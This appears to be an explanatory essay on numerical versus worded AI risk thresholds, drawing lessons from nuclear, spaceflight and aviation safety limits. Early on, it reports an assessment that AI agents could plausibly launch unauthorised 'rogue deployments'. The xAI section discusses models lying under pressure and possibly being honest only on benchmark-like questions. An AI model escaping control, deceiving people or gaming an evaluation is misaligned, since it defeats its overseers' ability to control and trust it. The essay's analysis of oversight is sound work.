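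Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For example, an observer might think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If reviewers would endorse "low" 95% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, their endorsement should reduce the observer's estimate only to about 14%.

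### METR's own report

METR also states its own conclusions in words rather than numbers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month to find out whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them "highly robust".

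METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it again finds that they are plausible but not highly robust, readers won't know whether the danger has stayed the same or grown tenfold. A probability range for each finding would make the two reports comparable, although METR would have had little data to base one on.

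METR acknowledged that its independence was limited. The four companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have silently left the project before approving the release of its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It still stood by all of its claims.

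Ajeya Cotra, the report's lead writer, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could "cleanly" verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that a wider group of people can work out what the standards should be. On this view, neither a number in a safety policy nor an auditor's opinion that the risk was "low" would help much until researchers agreed on how to measure the risk.

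### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, because it depends on a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Reviewers therefore had something definite to argue about, but most of the public could not follow the argument.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

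An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above the threshold. The public sentence accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close it was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met five days later.

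By then METR had much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would show the evidence to independent experts and let them publish their reasoning.

This arrangement helps the experts more than it helps everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers, a reason people worried about a race should take seriously. But METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have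 read it differently.

A numerical threshold reduces arguments about what the threshold means, but outsiders still need the data to check whether it has been crossed. With a threshold of 2 and the private data, METR and Anthropic could find out that they disagreed mainly about how to describe an estimate. If the threshold had been "dramatic acceleration", they would also have had to argue about what "dramatic" meant, even with the same data. A member of the public who knows the threshold is 2 but has none of the data can only choose whom to believe.

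Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. Still, he would like them to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because advance commitments are meant to guard against later excuses.

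### Two readings of OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with biological weapons.

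The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had applied only some of the required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. It read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring any model with High capability in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own misalignment as well as against misuse by hackers. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI had no direct test for this ability, but concluded from indirect tests and its staff's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

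Numbers would not have prevented this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether one condition was enough or both had to apply. A framework with a precise probability limit could contain the same ambiguity. If OpenAI's reading is right, the worded threshold still leaves outsiders to judge whether a model's autonomy was "long-range" from tests that measured something else.

OpenAI wrote the text, noticed the ambiguity and then chose the reading that allowed the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, to discourage vague drafting. No court has yet decided whether this principle applies to a safety framework under California's law.

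The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of their tiers. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says those assessments do not cover loss of control.

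Anyone can check this allegation by looking for the tiers in the published system cards, though the two sides may still disagree about whether the other assessments are an adequate substitute. The commitment is easy to verify because it concerns what a document contains rather than how dangerous a model is. OpenAI could fulfil it by printing "tier one" four times, and readers would then find those ratings as hard to check as "low".

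### Limits that are easy to check

xAI has chosen limits that leave less room for interpretation. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true.

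These are limits on test results, not risk, but they are much easier to apply than "sufficiently minimized". Two laboratories that ran MASK on the same model in the same way should get nearly the same score, and both would immediately know whether it was above or below 50%.

Outsiders would know much less about whether the model was safe. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions meets xAI's first condition, but a persistent user could keep rephrasing a question until the model answered it. The condition also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A weak model would fail if it answered every question with nonsense, and a model that could guide an expert through making a pathogen would pass if it refused often enough.

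The second condition has a similar weakness. A model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, and xAI gives no calculation linking that rate to the chance of losing control of an AI system. A model might also learn to be honest only on questions that resemble the benchmark. Cotra raises this problem about alignment benchmarks in general, where it is hard to tell whether a company has made its model safer or just trained it to do well on the test.

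Psychologists call a test reliable if different examiners get the same result, and valid if the result reflects what they want to know. Two driving examiners will agree on whether a learner can read a number plate from 20 metres away, but good eyesight doesn't make someone a careful driver. xAI's limits are reliable, but their validity is doubtful. Anthropic's old threshold for weapons was more valid, because it concerned actual help with a real weapon, but even Anthropic couldn't tell whether its model had reached it.

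Being checkable therefore doesn't make a threshold a good guide to danger, and a threshold that describes the danger well may be impossible to check. Companies could make a benchmark limit more valid by showing why a particular score is safe enough. To justify its limit of 1 in 20, xAI would have to estimate the probability of harm from a model with that score, which companies say they cannot yet do.

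## How have other fields set numerical limits, and what could AI policy borrow?

Nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation all have numerical targets for the risk of a rare disaster, but some are stricter than others. US nuclear regulators treat theirs as goals, NASA writes one into its contracts but can waive it, and aircraft makers have to meet theirs before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers. All three fields had more failure data than AI developers have, but people in them still argued over many of the same objections to setting a number.

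### Nuclear power: numbers as aims

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but doesn't define the phrase. For two decades regulators relied on cautious design rules, and nobody calculated how much risk remained. No method for calculating this existed until a 1975 study of reactor accidents, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

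In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Within two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee of safety experts recommended numerical safety goals. The committee accepted that risk estimates would be very uncertain and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement, but it thought numbers would give them a standard to check their judgement against.

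The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, after a two-year trial. It has two goals in words. One is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The other compares the risk to society with the risks of generating electricity in other ways. The policy then adds two numerical objectives:

- for an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents;
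- for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits work out at

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death, and

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

The NRC therefore took its limits from ordinary death statistics and needed reactor data only to check whether plants met them. The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and many people in the industry asked for 1%. The NRC's own staff did not want the numbers to appear as separate statements of what the commission expected, but the advisory committee insisted on them. The commission also avoided defining "significant" numerically. It said that a risk below 0.1% should not cause anyone special concern, but that a risk above it would not necessarily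 be significant.

The objectives do not bind any plant. In 1990 the commission decided that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements" because risk estimates were still too uncertain. Travers (2001), the NRC's top staff official, noted in the memo *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced several NRC decisions, mainly through the agency's guidelines on when existing plants must add safety features.

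For everyday decisions, NRC staff use quantities that engineers can calculate more easily. The yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance of a large, early release of radiation should be below 1 in 100,000. If a plant exceeds either figure, the NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that don't raise that risk.

Outsiders can roughly check the figure for core damage against experience, though nobody could check the cancer objective this way. Five large commercial reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the American aim, although most of those reactors were not American.

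### A precise number for an undefined event

The 1986 policy also proposed that the chance of "a large release of radioactive materials" should be below 1 in a million a year, but it did not define "large", and NRC staff spent several years trying to. In 1989 they suggested a release that could kill at least one person outside the plant soon after the accident. They then found that any definition they tried would make the 1 in a million limit far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to support. The commission let them stop in 1993.

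The probability was very precise, but it was useless without an equally clear description of the event. A probability in an AI company's promise about "a catastrophe" would be useless too unless the company clearly defined the term.

The NRC also left some harms out. The trial version of its goals excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. It promised instead to do everything necessary to keep that risk "very low". The final objectives cover only deaths from accidents and cancer, so they don't count contaminated land, which was among the worst effects of Chernobyl. After Fukushima, the NRC considered adding economic damage but decided against it.

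Although the NRC was comfortable with numbers, it used words for sabotage. AI companies could cite this to defend their own lack of numerical limits, since much of the risk they worry about comes from people who intend harm. But the NRC did not treat sabotage as a reason to leave out numbers for accidents.

Risk estimates can also change a great deal when they are recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a non-profit that often criticises the nuclear industry, compares two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. One plant's estimated accident risk was originally 13 times the other's, but after recalculation it was twice the other's. The new figure may well have been more accurate, but an outsider who saw only the totals could not tell whether the owner had corrected a mistake or chosen more convenient assumptions.

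### The argument over making the nuclear numbers binding

The NRC reopened the question when it drafted Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, which at one stage would have made the health objectives binding. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, opposed this on behalf of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. He argued that regulators should be able to measure whether a binding limit is met, and that detecting the few extra cancers the objectives allow would mean monitoring millions of people for decades. The National Academies had tried to plan such a study near American plants, but it was cancelled because it was unlikely to give a clear answer. Stein also expected endless disputes over the assumptions in companies' risk models.

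The final rule, from March 2026, is a compromise. Applicants have to propose a measure of overall risk and an objective for it, but they can choose which. In its replies to public comments, the NRC said that the 1986 objectives were one acceptable choice. It turned down one commenter who wanted "an actual number set" for acceptable risk, and another who wanted the health objectives in the rule because they put human health above efficiency. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm note, points out that a plant's owner will not have to show continuously that it is meeting its objective. In August the NRC asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which describes the approaches its staff would accept.

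Part 53, like California's and the EU's rules for AI, has the company propose its own objective. Unlike the AI rules, it doesn't allow the company to start a reactor until the NRC has accepted the objective and the analysis behind it.

### NASA: from rejecting estimates to requiring them

Early in the Apollo programme, NASA asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The answer was less than 5%. According to Trudy Bell and Karl Esch's *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (1989), NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and he ended the work. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment also says that a disappointing result led the agency to avoid such calculations until 1986. Its engineers instead listed the ways each part could fail and the consequences, without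 estimating how likely any failure was.

NASA had some reason to distrust the figure. Six of the seven Apollo crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If each mission's true chance of success had been 5%, the chance of a record that good would have been about 1 in 10 million. Either the calculation was badly wrong or the engineers had greatly improved the spacecraft since.

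But once NASA gave up on estimates, it had no way to notice that its staff disagreed about the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per launch, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

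Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut short a flight. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third was 1 in 300. The manager wrote "cannot quantify" and, when Feynman pressed him, gave a figure close to zero. Sherman Kent had found a similar spread when he questioned his colleagues about Yugoslavia, but at NASA the managers were more optimistic than the engineers, and the managers decided when to launch.

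Feynman's appendix reports that a safety officer at the launch site had already studied almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. The officer thought special care might bring the failure rate for the Shuttle's boosters below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

After *Challenger*, NASA gradually began using probability estimates. A study it commissioned in 1995 put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 131 per flight. By the last flights in 2011, the agency's estimate was about 1 in 90, and it calculated in hindsight that the earliest flights had been almost ten times as dangerous. In all, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The later estimates were roughly right, and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

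NASA kept flying the Shuttle at these odds because none of the estimates was tied to a limit. NASA did set a limit for the private spacecraft that replaced the Shuttle. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required the chance of losing a crew on a 210-day mission to the International Space Station to be no more than 1 in 270. NASA set this limit as the customer and could waive it.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* that NASA had no consistent way to determine whether a company met the limit, so one part of the agency might accept a spacecraft that another would reject. Before SpaceX's first flight with astronauts in 2020, NASA put the risk at 1 in 276. That met the limit by about 2%, but nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely, so the result is hardly more meaningful than Anthropic's estimate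 of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. The limit was more useful earlier, when designers used it as a target and had to look for the largest sources of risk.

### Aviation: how "extremely improbable" became one in a billion

American rules for airliners require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". In a 1988 advisory circular (a guidance document), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained that this meant a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Campos and colleagues note that one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

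Nobody could observe a rate that low, so regulators derived it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the steps in its guidance on certifying large aircraft. Historically, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in the agency's own word, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally:

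1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators had data for the first two figures and guessed the third. A limit can come from an imperfect calculation, as long as everyone can see where it came from and apply it the same way.

The same European guidance ties other words to probabilities, and each word to the worst effect that a failure of that likelihood may have.

| Term | Probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
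|---|---|---|
| Probable | More than 1 in 100,000 | Minor |
| Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | Major |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | Hazardous |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic |

Intelligence agencies' scales put everything below about 5% in a single band, while aviation has three bands below 1 in 100,000. Regulators also use the aviation bands to decide whether to approve a design, and a manufacturer can't get approval if a catastrophic failure is merely "remote".

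The standard binds manufacturers, although the number is in the guidance rather than the regulation. A company may propose another way to show that a failure is extremely improbable, but it has to convince the regulator before the aircraft enters service.

The FAA's 1988 circular says that numerical analysis should support engineering judgement rather than replace it. Regulators also don't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely a manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The circular does not apply its probability method to software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing. Instead, the more harm a software failure would do, the stricter the development process manufacturers have to follow.

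The exception for software is aviation's closest parallel to AI. Aviation has the best-known numerical limit, but for forty years it has judged software by how carefully people made it rather than by a failure rate. The objection to failure rates applies at least as strongly to AI, because developers write and can review each line of ordinary software, but they can't do that with the billions of learned numbers inside an AI model.

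A limit of one in a billion can also fail if a manufacturer underrates the severity of a failure, because a looser limit then applies. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rules allow a "major" failure to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one. MCAS also relied on one sensor, which the rule against single failures would have prohibited if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

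### Should a risk limit decide releases, or only help set other thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies use risk limits much as the NRC does. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI system's capabilities to possible harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

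Suppose a company's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and it estimates from its risk model that the risk will reach this level when novices using the AI can complete 30% of the laboratory steps towards a known pathogen. The company might set its capability threshold at 20% to allow for error. Its staff would then test each new AI model against that threshold instead of estimating the chance of an attack each time.

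Koessler and her colleagues give five arguments for having a risk limit at all:

- It concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one.
- It allows a company to treat different dangers consistently. Without it, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.
- It makes companies act on their risk estimates.
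- It stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.
- It leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so nobody locks in a measure that soon goes out of date.

They concede that a company could get the second benefit just by estimating its risks and spending its safety budget accordingly. The fourth benefit is harder to get any other way, because companies that have already built a model have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to find its risk acceptable.

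They also give four arguments against numerical limits. AI risk is extremely hard to estimate. AI has so many uses, good and bad, that a risk model can't easily cover them all. A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. And setting a limit requires difficult value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

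The first and third of these are the reasons for using the limit indirectly. If a company applies its risk limit to each release, the people estimating the risk know which answer will let the release go ahead. If the company instead uses the limit to set a capability threshold a year in advance, they don't yet know how the next model will score, so they have less reason to skew the estimate. This protection disappears if the company moves the threshold after seeing the score, which current law allows.

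An indirect limit can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because the number of attackers can grow while the threshold stays at 20%. The company would need to rerun its risk model regularly, even when no new AI model is due.

Koessler and her colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. A company could set its capability threshold higher than its risk limit implied if it had other reasons for doing so. That is reasonable while estimates are poor, but outsiders would have little ability to hold the company accountable unless it had to publish those reasons.

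Campos and his colleagues at SaferAI propose a stricter version. They would turn the risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. If a model reached a certain score on a test of hacking ability, for example, the company's security would have to block a certain share of simulated break-ins. If it didn't, the company would have to halt development until its security met that threshold. For harms that are hard to measure, they would accept a written description with a numerical probability, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Their version would be easier to check but would bring back the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, where crossing a threshold could have meant an indefinite halt.

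### One estimate under five designs

Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 3,000 chance each year that somebody will use its new model in an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The company is 90% sure that the true chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. For designs that need a limit, suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator could set that limit the way aviation did, by choosing a tolerable total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and dividing it equally among ten developers.

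| Design | What the company must do | What an outsider can check | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk limit sets a capability threshold | Add safeguards if the model's test score passes the threshold | The test score, and the risk model if published | Use a risk model that puts the threshold just above the new model |
| A published scale of risk words | Use the word for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Whether the word fits the estimate | Nudge the estimate across the edge of a band |
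| A published estimate with no automatic consequence | Publish the figure, the range and the assumptions | Each assumption, and changes over time | Leave out an awkward route to disaster |
| A limit on the upper end of the range | Hold the model back, because 1 in 100 is 100 times the limit | Whether the upper end is below the limit | Claim a narrower range |
| An outside body sets the limit and judges the risk | Satisfy the body that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 | The body's published reasons | Control the evidence that the body sees |

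Applying any limit requires deciding which estimate of the risk to compare with it. The company's 1 in 3,000 is a middle estimate, meaning the true risk is about equally likely to be higher or lower. The NRC uses the mean, which counts the worst possibilities more heavily. If the company's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten, the mean is about 1 in 350, more than eight times the middle estimate. If a policy doesn't specify which estimate to use, a company can choose the lower one.

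**The risk limit sets a capability threshold.** At 1 in 3,000, the new AI model's risk is more than three times the limit. If the company had used the same risk model to set its capability threshold, the new AI model should score above that threshold, and the company would have to find safeguards that cut the risk by about 70%. Outsiders with access to the AI model could repeat the capability test, but they would find it harder to check how the company converted its risk limit into a capability threshold. That conversion is where a company could most easily make a mistake or cheat. If it had assumed one serious attacker a year when four was more realistic, its threshold would be too lenient and later test results would make models look safer than they were.

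**A published scale of risk words** could have a separate word for each factor of ten. The company would only have to use the word for the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its range spans three bands, so an honest report would have to name all three. With such a scale, readers of Anthropic's report could have known how much worse "low" is than "very low". A company could still move to a safer-sounding word by changing its estimate from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 10,100, but readers would lose little information if it also had to publish the estimate.

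A company could publish its risk estimates with no automatic consequence, so it could still release the model the same day. It would have less reason to understate the risk than under a binding limit, though it might still fear headlines and lawsuits. Critics could replace any assumption they doubted and see how the estimate changed. But an alarming estimate may change nothing. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came just over three months after the estimate. The public learned of the estimate only from a congressional inquiry. Publishing it might have created pressure to act sooner.

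**A limit on the upper end of the range** would make the company's uncertainty count against it. If its range stayed as wide as it is now, its middle estimate would have to fall to about 1 in 300,000 before the upper end met the limit. Better evidence could also bring the upper end down, so the company would have a reason to pay for laboratory trials and outside testing. But overconfidence would also help it meet the limit, by making its range too narrow, and the officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident even without such an incentive. A regulator could require the company's forecasters to show first that they are accurate on questions that can be settled quickly, and could set a looser limit for the upper end than for the middle. With limits of 1 in 10,000 for the middle and 1 in 1,000 for the upper end, this company would still fail both, but a better-understood model with a middle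 estimate of 1 in 20,000 might pass.

**An outside body sets the limit and judges the risk.** Aviation works this way, so the company that profits from a release controls neither the limit nor the final estimate. The body's experts might disagree with the company's estimate of 1 in 3,000. If they estimated 1 in 20,000, the company could go ahead, but if they estimated 1 in 500, it would need much stronger safeguards. The body could ask two teams to make separate estimates and publish both so that outsiders could judge its work.

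A regulator could set two limits, which would give it an option between approval and a ban. British nuclear regulators do this, as Koessler and her colleagues explain. The regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, a plant has to keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost far more than it was worth. For AI, a regulator might set the limits for a deadly attack at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The company's middle estimate would fall between them, so it could release the model once it had added every safeguard whose cost was not "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. That phrase is also a term of degree, and critics of the British system have called it vague, but it would apply only to risks between the two limits.

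An outside body's decisions depend on the information it gets. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and it did not fully understand how MCAS had changed during development. AI regulators would depend on companies even more, because only the companies have their unreleased models, their records of attempted misuse and the computing power to run large tests. Regulators would need the right to demand that evidence and enough staff of their own to know what to ask for.
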